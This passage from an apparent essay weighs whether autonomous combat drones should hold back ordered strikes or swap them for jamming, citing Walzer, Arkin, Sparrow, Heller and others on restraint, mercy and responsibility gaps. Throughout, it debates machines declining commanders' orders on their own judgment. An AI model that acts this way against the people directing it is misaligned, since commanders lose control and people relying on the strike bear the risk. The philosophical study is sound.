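Opponents of machine restraint can point to two decisions not to strike Osama bin Laden in 1999. In February, according to a chronology in the NZ Herald, intelligence reports placed him near a hunting camp in Afghanistan used by visitors from the United Arab Emirates. American forces prepared a strike, but policymakers worried that it might kill an Emirati prince, and it did not go ahead. A CIA official called that decision "a lost opportunity". In May, sources reported his location in Kandahar in great detail over five nights. Again there was no strike, because the military doubted the precision of the reports and feared collateral damage.

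The officials who held back in February expected another chance. In a passage quoted by National Review, the 9/11 Commission describes CIA officers hoping that bin Laden would return to the camp while the military stayed ready to strike. In March, the White House official Richard Clarke called an Emirati official to express concern about possible links between Emiratis and bin Laden. Less than a week later, the camp was gone, according to the Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*. Clarke's call was meant to put pressure on bin Laden's hosts, but it may have lost the United States its second chance to strike.

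These cases are famous because of what bin Laden did afterwards. Nobody keeps a list of withheld strikes whose targets turned out to be the wrong people, so the known cases probably make restraint look more harmful than it is.

A simple formula shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that a strike now would kill *c* civilians on average and a later strike would kill none. Let *r* be the probability that a later opportunity comes, *d* the number of people the target kills in the meantime, and *L* the number it goes on to kill if it escapes for good. Waiting costs fewer lives when

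*c* > *d* + (1 − *r*) × *L*.

If *d* is 0.5, *L* is 5 and *r*, the probability of a second chance, is 0.8, waiting is better only when the immediate strike would kill more than 1.5 civilians on average. If *r* falls to 0.5, the threshold doubles to 3.

Restraint therefore carries little risk when the target is a bridge, which can be struck later, and much more when it is a missile launcher about to fire. The drone in the radar case has almost no second chance to strike, because the aircraft arrives in minutes. Reversibility is a weak argument for restraint there, though it could still justify an abort rule for most fixed targets.

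Drones may also make a second chance more likely. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula (2024), a retired U.S. Air Force general, points out that uncrewed aircraft can usually stay over a target for longer than crewed ones, which leaves more time to verify it. But he also argues that speed saves lives, because the side that finds and attacks targets faster will finish the war sooner, with fewer casualties on both sides. Both claims could be true, since a force could wait over a doubtful target and still strike a confirmed one quickly.

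Armed forces could settle much of this by recording, for every strike they withhold, whether they had identified the target correctly, whether they found it again and what it did in the meantime.

### Who bears the risk while the machine waits

Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they fear being killed themselves. Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot need not put its own survival first, or even try to protect itself. He says it can therefore hold fire when it is unsure of a target, and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary.

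He also cites evidence that soldiers fall well short of the law's standards. In a 2006 U.S. Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% said they had needlessly damaged civilians' property or hit or kicked a civilian. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report such mistreatment as those with low levels. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines thought that troops should treat civilians respectfully. The survey shows that troops' conduct could improve, but it doesn't show that a machine would do better.

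In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, Pfaff (2020) describes soldiers who burst into a room looking for an insurgent and see several children running towards them with knives. In a Sikh village, the soldiers might recognise the knives as ceremonial and see that the children are playing. Pfaff uses the scene to show how much background knowledge a machine would need. But a robot would need that knowledge less urgently than a soldier, because it would not fear for itself and the knives could hardly hurt it. It could wait and see what the children did.

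The United States made a related argument to the UN expert group in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), which observes that troops under fire have little time to take precautions, putting civilians at greater risk. If robots scout ahead of a patrol, the troops can keep a greater distance from the enemy and "exercise tactical patience". Weapons that automatically shoot down rockets and mortar shells also give commanders time to consider their response. But these weapons provide that time by firing immediately, so they are better evidence for machines that protect people than for machines that hold back.

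Arkin's argument is weaker when people depend on the machine, because its being expendable does not protect them. A robot at the front of a patrol can hold fire until it has confirmed that a man is carrying a rocket launcher, but the delay may endanger the soldiers behind it. In the radar case, the aircrew would die if holding off the strike turned out to be a mistake.

Several defenders of autonomous weapons hold that states owe a special duty to their troops. Pfaff argues that citizens who defend their country are entitled to every advantage at the least possible risk, and that banning autonomous weapons would be a moral failure if it endangered them. In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, the retired Marine officer T. X. Hammes finds it hard to imagine a more unethical decision than sending citizens to war without the weapons to win. *Out of the loop*, a legal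 defence of these weapons, adds that the law of war has never required a fair fight. None of them discusses a drone that declines a strike, but their reasoning counts against one that puts aircrew at greater risk to spare bystanders.

Soldiers' safety and civilians' safety can conflict, but restraint sometimes protects both. Galliott and Scholz want weapons to avoid attacks on friendly troops as well as on protected people, and a drone that recognised its own side's vehicles would save soldiers by not firing on them. Restraint can also reduce later attacks. Luke Condra, Joseph Felter and colleagues estimated in 2010 that a typical incident in which international forces caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan led to six additional violent incidents in the same district over the next six weeks. But they found no similar effect in Iraq, so a commander could not rely on restraint to reduce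 later attacks.

Other evidence from Afghanistan is less favourable to Arkin. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied classified American data from mid-2010 to mid-2011, found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. This suggests that removing pilots from danger is not enough to make them careful. The finding does not refute a claim about future software, because people controlled those drones and the missions may have been more difficult.

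A fair test would compare machines and soldiers in the same situations, counting civilian and friendly deaths separately. It would have to include escort missions, where other people are at risk if the machine holds fire, as well as missions where the machine is alone.

### When nobody can reach the drone

Built-in restraint matters most when no person can intervene, which Hammes expects to become normal. He describes Russian and Ukrainian forces flying hundreds of drones at a time and jamming the radio links that the other side's pilots need. He sees full autonomy as the logical conclusion, because a fully autonomous drone doesn't need a link that can be jammed. If he is right, armed forces will deliberately launch drones that cannot receive new instructions, and only the software will be able to respond if circumstances change.

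Requiring human approval would not work for a drone with no link to its controller, because the drone could never get permission to fire. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) examines whether autonomous weapons could recognise surrender and considers requiring them to get a controller's permission before each attack. He concludes that neither this nor any of his other proposed solutions is likely to succeed entirely.

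Commanders have good reason to dislike software that can decline a strike, even if it usually declines for the right reasons, because other people's lives may depend on the strike. *Military robotics and the robotics community's responsibility*, an article on the duties of robot designers, lists as one counterargument to ethical military robots that the armed forces may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders.

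Suppose a plan requires ten drones to strike ten radars, and each drone has a 5% chance of mistakenly holding back. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten strike is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The commander can allow for this by sending spare drones. But copies of the same software may well make the same mistake in the same conditions. If all ten always err together, there is a 95% chance that all of them strike and a 5% chance that none does. Spares running the same software would not help, and a formation of aircraft could fly into ten working radars.

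Pfaff mentions three armed robots that American forces took to Iraq in 2007 but reportedly never used, because their guns moved when they should not have. Commanders might also distrust drones that held back unpredictably and decide not to use them, in which case the drones' restraint would not protect anyone.

Supporters can answer that restraint can be predictable. To limit harm from autonomous weapons, the campaign group Article 36 (2025) wants a clear requirement that users adequately understand a system and its potential effects in the context of use. A commander who understands when her drone will strike must also understand when it will not, so this requirement would also address much of the military objection. It would be easier to meet with short, explicit rules than with complicated ones.

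Pfaff similarly wants commanders to know how a machine will interpret their instructions. Where operators cannot intervene, he would allow only systems that commanders can trust to perform at least as well as soldiers. He describes a case in Iraq that shows how hard this can be. Software recommended a convoy route because it had no recent attacks, and American soldiers died there. The route had no recent attacks because it was so dangerous that convoys had stopped using it. A drone that used past sightings to estimate the chance of meeting civilians could make a similar mistake about a village nobody had recently observed.

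To resolve this dispute, testers should check both whether the drone makes the right choice and whether officers who have trained with it can predict that choice. They should describe a scene to the officers, cut the drone's radio link and ask what it will do. If the officers are usually right, the argument from military planning becomes much weaker.

### An enemy who learns what stops it

If a drone holds back whenever it detects people near a target, its enemy has a reason to keep people there. In the worst case, a rule designed to protect civilians would put them in danger. Deptula faced a version of this problem in 1998 and 1999, when he commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The Iraqi military placed surface-to-air weapons near legally protected sites, knowing that the patrols would respect those sites. The tactic could be more reliable against software,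 because an enemy could try different arrangements until the drones turned back.

An enemy might be able to exploit a machine's restraint without using real civilians. Sparrow suggests that a machine could treat any human-sized heat source within half a metre of a firearm's radar echo as a combatant. Fighters who knew the rule could put their rifles a metre away until the drone had passed. Galliott and Scholz raise the possibility of a red cross that only a weapon's sensor can detect. If fighters misused such an emblem, people on the ground could not report it because they would not see it.

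Supporters of restraint reply that such tricks are already illegal. Galliott and Scholz classify a false red cross as perfidy under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, but that article covers deceptions used to kill, injure or capture an adversary. It might not cover an emblem that only keeps a missile away. Article 38 does cover that case, because it bans improper use of the emblem, and Article 51 forbids using civilians as shields. A heated dummy beside a radar is harder to fit under any of these rules. Galliott and Scholz also accept that many fighters ignore the law. The prohibitions can help to punish the deception afterwards, but they don't settle whether the drone should strike.

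Their supporters reply more convincingly that human soldiers can also fall for false surrenders and have to deal with human shields. The comparison doesn't clearly favour either side. A soldier who hears about one false white flag will be warier of the next, while a drone will keep falling for the same trick until somebody changes its software. But a single update can correct a whole fleet, and soldiers may overreact by refusing to trust any white flag. Sparrow explains that this would harm their own side too, because accepting surrender saves not only the people who give up but also victors who would have died if the fighting had continued.

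In Iraq, Deptula responded by ordering attacks with inert bombs, which contain no explosive and do their damage by impact. He says this eliminated threats that explosive weapons could not lawfully have removed. This was a human commander's choice of another kinetic weapon, not a machine's choice of a non-kinetic option, but it shows why a force with several options is harder to exploit. An enemy that puts people beside a radar saves it if a drone turns back, but gains much less if the drone switches to jamming or an inert bomb.

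To measure the problem, a team would play the enemy and try to stop the drone, then try the same tricks on human crews. The important results would be each trick's cost, its success rate and the time defenders take to correct the weakness.

### Calming a crisis or making force easier

A non-kinetic act may avoid deaths that the other side would want to avenge. In June 2019, Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes on targets such as radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He said a general had estimated that 150 people would die, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of a drone. American forces reportedly carried out cyberattacks on Iranian systems instead. No larger exchange followed that summer, but in January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at bases housing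 American troops. We can't tell from this one case whether the cyberattacks helped to prevent a war in 2019 or the cancelled strikes encouraged Iran to take more risks.

*Digital Escalation Potential*, an essay on AI and military ethics, warns that peace-promoting measures will generally lead to escalation if the enemy sees restraint as weakness. Its evidence on AI comes from early wargames with language models, and later studies found that such models' choices were sensitive to wording, but the warning about enemies applies with or without AI. An enemy can also mistake a milder act for the start of a larger one. Air forces often jam radars just before they bomb, so the radar's crew might take the drone's jamming as the first stage of an attack and fire at whatever they could find.

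Non-kinetic effects can also spread well beyond their target. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a cyberattack that Western governments blamed on Russia disabled modems on a satellite network used by the Ukrainian military. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which was not fighting. Jamming usually has a shorter reach and stops when the transmitter does, which makes it a safer substitute than most cyber operations.

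The history of non-lethal weapons is another reason for doubt. In October 2002, about 40 Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. After three days, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic derived from the opioid fentanyl into the building, partly to stop the militants from setting off their bombs. The forces then stormed the theatre and shot the militants, many of whom were reportedly unconscious. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the gas and the lack of prompt treatment.

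Defenders of the operation can reply that the bombs might have killed many more people. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas and found that the authorities had planned the rescue badly. But the gas, supposedly a milder weapon, killed many of the people it was meant to save. Soldiers still used lethal force after the gas, though they could presumably have handcuffed unconscious militants.

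American forces used tear gas in a similar way in Vietnam. Officials first defended it as a humane option where enemy fighters were mixed with civilians. Troops later used it to drive fighters out of bunkers and tunnels into the open, where gunfire, artillery or bombs could reach them. Jamming can also replace an attack or assist one. It might let a transport aircraft pass safely without a strike on the radar, or help a bomber reach a city.

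Critics also fear that less dangerous tools will make leaders more willing to use force. Sharkey (2012) observes that robots may eventually replace combatants without risk to their operators. They can also carry several weapons, so commanders need not decide beforehand how to use them. Pfaff quotes the ethicist Christian Enemark, who argues that leaders may feel less anxious about using force when they have less reason to think about deaths among their own troops and the grieving families. A non-kinetic option could remove another reason to hesitate, the thought of enemy deaths.

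Pfaff thinks this concern may be overstated. American drone strikes increased over a decade without escalating into wider wars, and the conflicts in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia began before the drones arrived. He adds that a more precise weapon is better when force is justified, but that no weapon makes unjustified force acceptable. This argument is about whether a particular attack is right, not whether leaders will order more attacks. Pfaff recognises the difference and recommends strict oversight.

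The effect has been measured more directly in policing. In 2010 Chicago began issuing Tasers to ordinary patrol officers. The economists Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger found that Taser use rose sharply, at first with little reduction in other kinds of force, as critics of non-lethal weapons would predict. Officers substituted Tasers for other force more often after retraining, and fewer officers were injured, but the number of injured civilians did not fall, and there was no evidence that officers fired their guns less often.

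Machine substitution differs in that the drone jams only after a commander has ordered a strike. Each substitution therefore replaces a strike that would otherwise have happened, unless the commander ordered it only because she expected the drone to jam instead. She might approve a doubtful target more readily, or check it less carefully, if she believed the software would catch her mistakes.

Arkin and Pfaff explain the USS Vincennes's attack on the Iranian airliner differently. Arkin suggests that the crew interpreted new information to fit what they already believed, a human weakness that a machine could avoid. Pfaff attributes the disaster to the crew trusting the ship's computer over data that pointed to a civilian aircraft. Arkin's explanation supports giving people a machine that checks their decisions, but if Pfaff is right, they might then stop checking for themselves.

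An armed force could test whether officers approve more strikes when they know a drone can hold fire or use jamming instead. It would give two groups of officers the same targets and tell only one group about the drone's options. If that group approved many more strikes, the drone's restraint would reduce harm overall only if it prevented more harm than the extra orders caused.

### Soldiers' lives and civilians' lives

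Records and experiments could narrow most of these disagreements, which concern what machines, commanders and enemies would do. But they cannot determine how much danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians, so two people who agreed on every probability in the radar case could still disagree about what the drone should do.

The philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state fighting terrorists should put its soldiers' safety ahead of that of bystanders who are neither its citizens nor under its control. They saw a soldier as a citizen in uniform, whom the state may endanger only for a compelling reason. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer rejected this ranking and held that soldiers should take as much care around enemy civilians as around their own. Pfaff applies a similar test to machines, saying that a state should not use autonomous weapons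 in enemy territory if it would not use them at home. He allows that the dangers of war might change what a state would accept in both places.

Both positions imply a weight for a civilian's life relative to a soldier's. On the invented figures for the radar case, someone who gives a bystander's life more than about half the weight of an airman's should prefer turning back to striking. They should prefer striking to jamming only if they give the bystander's life less than about a twelfth of the airman's weight. Kasher and Yadlin could probably agree with Margalit and Walzer about a drone with a good jammer, though they might disagree about one that could only strike or turn back.

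A better substitute for the strike therefore makes the moral disagreement matter less, but cannot remove it, since jammers fail and some drones will not carry one. Somebody must decide before launch how to weigh the aircrew's lives against those of bystanders, even if nobody writes the weight down as a number. Programming a drone to turn back whenever it detects civilians gives the aircrew's lives no weight in that decision. If people launch a drone that cannot turn back, they give no weight to bystanders it detects on the way.

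## Can the choice to spare someone be handed to a machine at all?

Even if testing settled every practical dispute and showed that drones hold back from unlawful strikes at least as reliably as soldiers, some philosophers and lawyers would still object to leaving the choice to a drone. They think a soldier who spares an enemy does something no machine can do. Their favourite examples come from the philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977).

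### The man holding up his trousers

Walzer collected stories about "naked soldiers", enemies whom a soldier could lawfully have shot but who seemed too defenceless or too ordinary to kill. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a man, presumably taking a message to an officer, jump out of the enemy trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench, but the trousers were part of the reason, because he had come to Spain to shoot at "Fascists" and this man looked like a fellow creature.

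In another story, British soldiers at Anzio in Italy in 1944 noticed a German soldier enjoying the spring weather, unaware that they could see him. They debated whether to kill him and decided to scare him away instead. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

Walzer accepts that killing such men breaks no rule of war. But he thinks the refusals to kill them show something basic about those rules, because saying that someone has a right to life means recognising a fellow creature whose life is worth as much as one's own.

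The Anzio story is the closest to the radar case because the soldiers substituted a warning for a lethal shot. As far as we know from the stories, though, nobody had ordered the soldiers to kill that particular German, or Orwell to shoot the runner. They had discretion, whereas the drone has an order. If it destroys the radar, a person has already chosen the strike, but there is no pilot who might have looked down and changed his mind.

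### The ability to do otherwise

In *What's so bad about killer robots?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2016) treats autonomous weapons as carrying out their programmers' decisions. He argues that they lack the ability to do otherwise, in this case to hold fire. A soldier can lower his gun because he pities the man in his sights, and Leveringhaus thinks that protecting this freedom is essential to keeping our humanity in war. He doesn't want soldiers to show mercy every time, since pity might be misplaced, for example towards a militia about to commit a massacre.

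The radar drone can, in one sense, do something other than strike, because it can jam the radar or turn back. Its software would give a different output for a different sensor reading, but it always gives the same output for the same reading. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether people have any more freedom than this.

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), Leveringhaus argues that autonomous weapons leave people unable to revise a decision to kill. This version of his argument depends less on the machine's own freedom than on whether the commander can change her mind. She can if the drone's link works, but she can't if it has failed, however many options the drone has. She also can't take back the order after firing an ordinary missile that nobody can recall, although a drone may fly for hours before it strikes, which gives her longer to regret the order. Leveringhaus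 himself concludes that the argument is not enough to show that autonomous weapons are morally repugnant. He considers their unpredictability the real problem at present.

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was more concerned with the people who would die. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he observed that even when force is lawful, people may decide against it because "something holds them back", and that autonomous weapons rule this out. If armed forces calibrate the weapons to use all the force the law allows, people whom soldiers would have spared will die. He also thought the weapons would leave their targets no hope of mercy.

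Heyns's prediction about deaths depends on how armed forces set up the weapons, since a drone that used less force than the law allows would spare some of the people he expects to die. His point about hope is harder to answer, because a radar crew cannot plead with a rule about when to jam their radar.

### A permission that becomes an instruction

Shany and Shereshevsky have developed these ideas into the most careful argument against handing over the choice. It has five steps:

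1. The law of war generally permits force against lawful targets without requiring it.
2. Soldiers and commanders often use less force than the law permits. They may feel compassion, want to limit the carnage so that reconciliation comes sooner, or have no reason they could name.
3. A state could program a weapon that obeys the law perfectly to attack every lawful target it identifies. The permission would then work as an instruction.
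4. Neither the person who launches such a weapon nor the people it attacks could reasonably believe that events might still turn out differently.
5. Human dignity depends partly on the sense that people's choices shape their lives, so the loss of choice is a wrong even if the weapon never breaks the law.

Shany and Shereshevsky summarize the argument by calling the legal limit on harm a "ceiling" and the harm that armed forces actually do a "floor". The weapon in the third step would raise the floor to the ceiling, meaning that armed forces would do as much harm as the law allows.

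The technology doesn't force a state to take that step. Rules of engagement already keep soldiers well below the legal limit, and officers could put the same rules into software. Much of the gap between floor and ceiling probably comes from orders like these rather than from individual mercy. The third step also describes a weapon that searches for its own targets. But the drone in the radar case attacks one radar that a commander picked, so she has already decided which other lawful targets to leave alone.

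The argument about choice is more distinctive, because Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice whatever the motive, even if it is a whim. If a state programmed its drones to spare one lawful target in twenty at random, nobody facing them could be certain of dying, yet hardly anyone would think the drones treated people with dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky could rightly answer that a lottery is not a human choice, but then an uncertain outcome is not enough for dignity. Orwell's choice seems valuable because he looked at a particular man and responded to what he saw, which makes motive relevant again.

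They also demand little of the person who chooses. Their objection doesn't cover software that recommends targets to a human operator, because the operator can still say no, and they think even a constrained choice could be enough. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, describe operators who approve as many as 80 such recommendations an hour, or one every 45 seconds. If approving targets at that rate preserves human choice, a commander who spends an hour deciding when her drone should strike, jam or turn back has arguably exercised more choice than those operators.

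### When the machine can hold back

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced the harm of war, that benefit could outweigh their argument. They describe the argument as raising the bar for using such weapons, but don't say how high the bar should be. They also accept that a machine able to refrain from lawful force would weaken the argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. They are less sure how much it would weaken the part about choice, because programmers would have scripted the restraint too. And a machine that imitated people might imitate their fear and hatred as well as their mercy.

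A drone with a jammer could be a machine of this kind. Suppose nobody is near the radar except its crew, who have not surrendered. The drone may lawfully kill them, but its menu requires it to jam whenever jamming would protect the aircraft equally well, so it uses less force than the law permits. The objection that machines would use all the force the law allows is therefore much weaker against a drone with a good non-kinetic option.

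Part of the argument still holds. When thousands of soldiers each decide whether to shoot, no single order can stop all of them from showing mercy, but a ministry could remove a whole fleet's restraint with one software update, perhaps when the war was going badly. No lawyer would have listed men holding up their trousers either, and a machine choosing from a menu can spare only the kinds of people its writers thought of.

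Open discretion might do better with cases nobody foresaw. A language model has very probably learned from texts that discuss Orwell's story, and it might well spare the runner. But earlier experiments found that models' choices shifted with the language of the prompt and between identical runs, so whether a model spared the man could depend on factors that had nothing to do with him.

A person could also oppose machines that decide to kill and still accept machines that decide to spare. A drone that can only abort an ordered strike, or replace it with jamming, never deliberately kills anyone whom a person had not already decided to attack. This is a good reason to treat restraint more leniently than targeting. But in the radar case, sparing the bystanders increases the danger to the aircrew, so the drone is still making a choice about who lives.

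### Real soldiers and imagined machines

Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who does not exist. In his view, an autonomous weapon only executes rules that people gave it, so whenever it kills, a person has decided to kill. He adds that many of the objections would also condemn weapons and tactics that armed forces have used for decades. The Mark 46 torpedo, which entered service in the early 1960s, can attack any submarine it finds within range, and soldiers have long fired into areas without knowing who was there.

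Heller doubts that mercy has much effect in modern war. A bombardier at 25,000 feet can't see whether a man is holding up his trousers. Compassion also doesn't prevent mistakes. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% in Afghanistan. He also points out that about 90% of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy in combat, but this is weak evidence about mercy because it counts the soldiers who fired, not the enemies they spared.

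He also answers the point about hope. The victim of a long-range attack usually can't tell whether a person or a machine launched it, so the radar's crew would have no more reason to despair if a drone attacked than if a piloted aircraft did. A victim who faces a human killer may suffer more, knowing that the killer could show pity but won't.

Heller sides with the sergeant in the Anzio story. He argues that a spared soldier may kill later, and that an army that often spared the enemy would lose. He overstates this when he writes that killing later is "precisely" what the German would do, since he goes on to say that soldiers cannot know what such a man will do. A non-kinetic option also makes mercy less dangerous than it was at Anzio. The German walked away with everything he had seen, but if the jamming works, the radar's crew cannot guide a missile at the aircraft while it passes.

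Heller does not object to machines that refuse unlawful orders. He thinks programmers could build basic legal rules into a weapon so that no commander could make it attack people it had identified as civilians. He would count this as an improvement on soldiers, who can disobey illegal orders but, he believes, more often carry them out. Presumably he would welcome a drone that held back because of the bystanders and see little value in one that held back to spare the crew.

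Schwarz and Renic reply that the critics' argument never depended on people being good. Flawed people made the law of war for flawed people, on the assumption that whoever uses force understands what it means to kill. Unlike a machine, a soldier who fires into an area without seeing anyone still has that understanding.

They also accuse Heller of idealising machines just as he says others idealise soldiers. As evidence that machines recognise objects as well as people do, he cites an accuracy figure of 94.78% from a company whose software sorts photographs of consumer products. Another figure of nearly 95% comes from a promotional video for a scanner that looks for hidden weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

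Their complaint about the evidence is fair, but better evidence could answer it, and Shany and Shereshevsky assume perfect compliance with the law anyway. The point about understanding would remain however good the sensors became, and it is strongest against a machine that kills. Jamming a radar without understanding what a life is worth seems much less troubling, at least for the people near the radar.

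Heller concedes that nobody can refute the view that it is worse for a machine to kill someone than for a soldier to do so by mistake. Few critics go that far. Sparrow argues in *Robots and respect* that there are sufficient grounds for a ban, but he also grants that the case for autonomous weapons would be strong if they killed fewer noncombatants than human troops do.

### The right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) makes two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that moral judgment can't be reduced to a list of rules, so no machine can reproduce it. The second is that even if a machine made the same decisions as a good person in every case, it would not make them for the right reasons.

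They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. A state whose people mostly belong to that group invades his country, so he enlists. He kills only enemy soldiers and follows all the rules. Most people would find something wrong with what he does, even though a decent soldier might have killed the same people. An autonomous weapon doesn't act from hatred, but it doesn't act for moral reasons either.

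Purves and colleagues argue that an autonomous weapon is not an inert tool, because its purpose is to discriminate between targets and between courses of action. They are replying to the suggestion that the designers' reasons count, since the designers wrote the rules. Their argument applies to the drone in the radar case, whose software selects the means.

It made no difference to the man Orwell spared whether Orwell held his fire because of the man's trousers or because he was in a hurry to get back. Purves and colleagues object that autonomous weapons cannot act for moral reasons, but they allow that this objection might well be overridden if the weapons could be expected to cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. On that view, the lack of moral reasons should decide the matter only when people and machines would do about equally well.

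Reasons also matter practically, because they help predict what will happen next time. A pilot who holds fire because he sees people will probably do so again elsewhere. A drone tested in the early morning may hold back because its detector responds to the long shadows people cast at that hour. It would spare everyone in those tests but might strike at noon. Testers should therefore find out what in the scene makes the drone hold back, as well as how often it does so. They can do this without deciding whether machines have reasons in the moral sense.

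### Neither following the law nor breaking it

Holland Michel sees a drawback in weapons that can refuse unlawful orders, an ability many people assume would be an improvement. Amnesty International, for instance, objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order. Holland Michel argues that compliance links a person's intention to the law. If a commander means to carry out an unlawful strike and the machine stops her, the result may be what the law requires, but she did not bring it about by deciding to follow the law. He calls what she has done "some third thing", neither compliance nor noncompliance. The more explicitly designers aim the refusal at legal rules, the more it diminishes her ability to follow those rules deliberately, and he thinks the lawful use of autonomous weapons depends on that ability.

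Ordinary safety devices are a useful test of this argument. A lorry with a speed limiter keeps to the limit even when the driver presses the pedal to the floor, and the traffic police require nothing more of him. Some cars will not start if the driver has been drinking. A drunk man who tries to start one deserves no credit for staying off the road, and "some third thing" fits his behaviour. But hardly anyone would remove the device to give him back the chance to obey the law, so Holland Michel could be right about the driver without having given a reason to object to the device.

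Unlike a speed limit, the law of war requires people to think as well as to avoid certain results. A commander who did not verify her target has arguably failed in her duty even if the drone then turns back, and no refusal mechanism can do her checking for her. This is the strongest part of Holland Michel's case. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person who deliberately takes a substantial step towards a war crime can already be guilty of an attempt if the crime fails for reasons independent of their intentions. A machine's refusal would presumably be such a reason.

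His argument is much weaker against a commander who made the stopping rule part of her order, as someone might give her car keys to a friend before a party. It is stronger if a manufacturer or a ministry installed the rule and she does not know about it or would have rejected it. Most commanders would probably fall in between, using equipment whose rules they had accepted but not written.

The commander in the radar case did not mean to break the law either. She did not know about the people beside the radar, and she might well have called off the strike if she had. The broken link, not the drone, took away her chance to decide.

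Holland Michel's concern about agency is most serious when a machine with open discretion replaces an ordered strike with another action, because perhaps nobody intended that action. A commander who approved a list of options that included jamming at least intended jamming under certain conditions.

### Robots that never kill

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in 2013 that autonomous robots should be pacifists. He reasoned that the people who build a robot determine its values, so they should not program it to kill human beings intentionally or to take part in war. Most of his reasons do not require the reader to be a pacifist. He thought that even if military robots obeyed the law and made war less inhumane in some ways, this would not make up for the harms of modern warfare.

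On this view, even a drone carrying only a jammer is unacceptable if it clears the way for a bomber. But Tonkens also defended a weaker claim, that states should not pursue automated warfare unless it is the most pacifist option available, they have reasonably explored the alternatives, and they are promoting peace in other ways. This claim might allow a state to send a drone with a jammer and no missile. No machine would then decide to kill anyone, which would answer much of the objection that Leveringhaus and Heyns raise.

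A drone without missiles would sometimes protect the aircraft less well, and the aircrew would bear most of the extra risk. But in the radar case, if there were no bystanders and a strike would kill three of the radar crew, the invented figures would give 3.05 expected deaths for the strike and 0.22 for jamming. Anyone who thinks Orwell was right not to shoot has a reason to give the radar crew's lives some weight. If the ministry bought only drones without missiles, it would be choosing in advance to spare the radar crew, and neither the commander nor the software could use the drone to kill them.

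## Who is responsible when the machine holds back and people are harmed?

If the drone jams the radar instead of destroying it, people may still die. The jamming may fail, letting the radar guide a missile into the aircraft and kill its crew of two. Or the jamming may work but also block the radio channel that ambulances in a nearby town depend on, so that somebody dies waiting for help. Philosophers have argued for two decades about who is responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm, but in war they have mostly considered machines that kill the wrong people.

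### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the two usual conditions for blame, control and knowledge. A machine's operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes.

Machines that learn from experience don't fit this pattern. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, estimates how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to plan its route. The rover then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no steering command. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover relied on pictures it had collected on Mars. Nobody had enough control over the rover's action to take responsibility for it,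 and Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much, and considered who might answer for it:

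- The programmer may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong people. And if the weapon really makes its own choices, blaming the programmer is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commander accepts some risk by sending the weapon, as a gunner does when a shell might land off target. But the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame her for its choices.
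- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child can decide whom to shoot, so the adults who sent him do not fully control him, but he is too young to bear the blame. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He thought that respect for enemies requires, at a minimum, that somebody be responsible for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who that was and why they did it. He accepted that accidents happen in war, but objected to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

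A drone with a fixed menu is more like the candle than the rover, because the rule "jam the radar if there are civilians beside it" does not change during the flight and the commander can read it beforehand. The detector could still create a responsibility gap, since it probably learned from examples and may fail in ways nobody predicted. The gap could be much wider if the drone had open discretion.

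### When the victims are on the drone's own side

If the aircrew die because the drone held back, the only people who intended their deaths are the enemy crew who fired the missile. That crew broke no law, because the law of war permits attacks on military aircraft. The families' complaint is therefore against their own side, for failing to protect the aircrew.

This complaint differs from the one Sparrow described. The aircrew had accepted the risk of death, presumably on the understanding that their commanders would take reasonable care of them. Their families will want to know who decided that the crew should fly without the strike meant to protect them.

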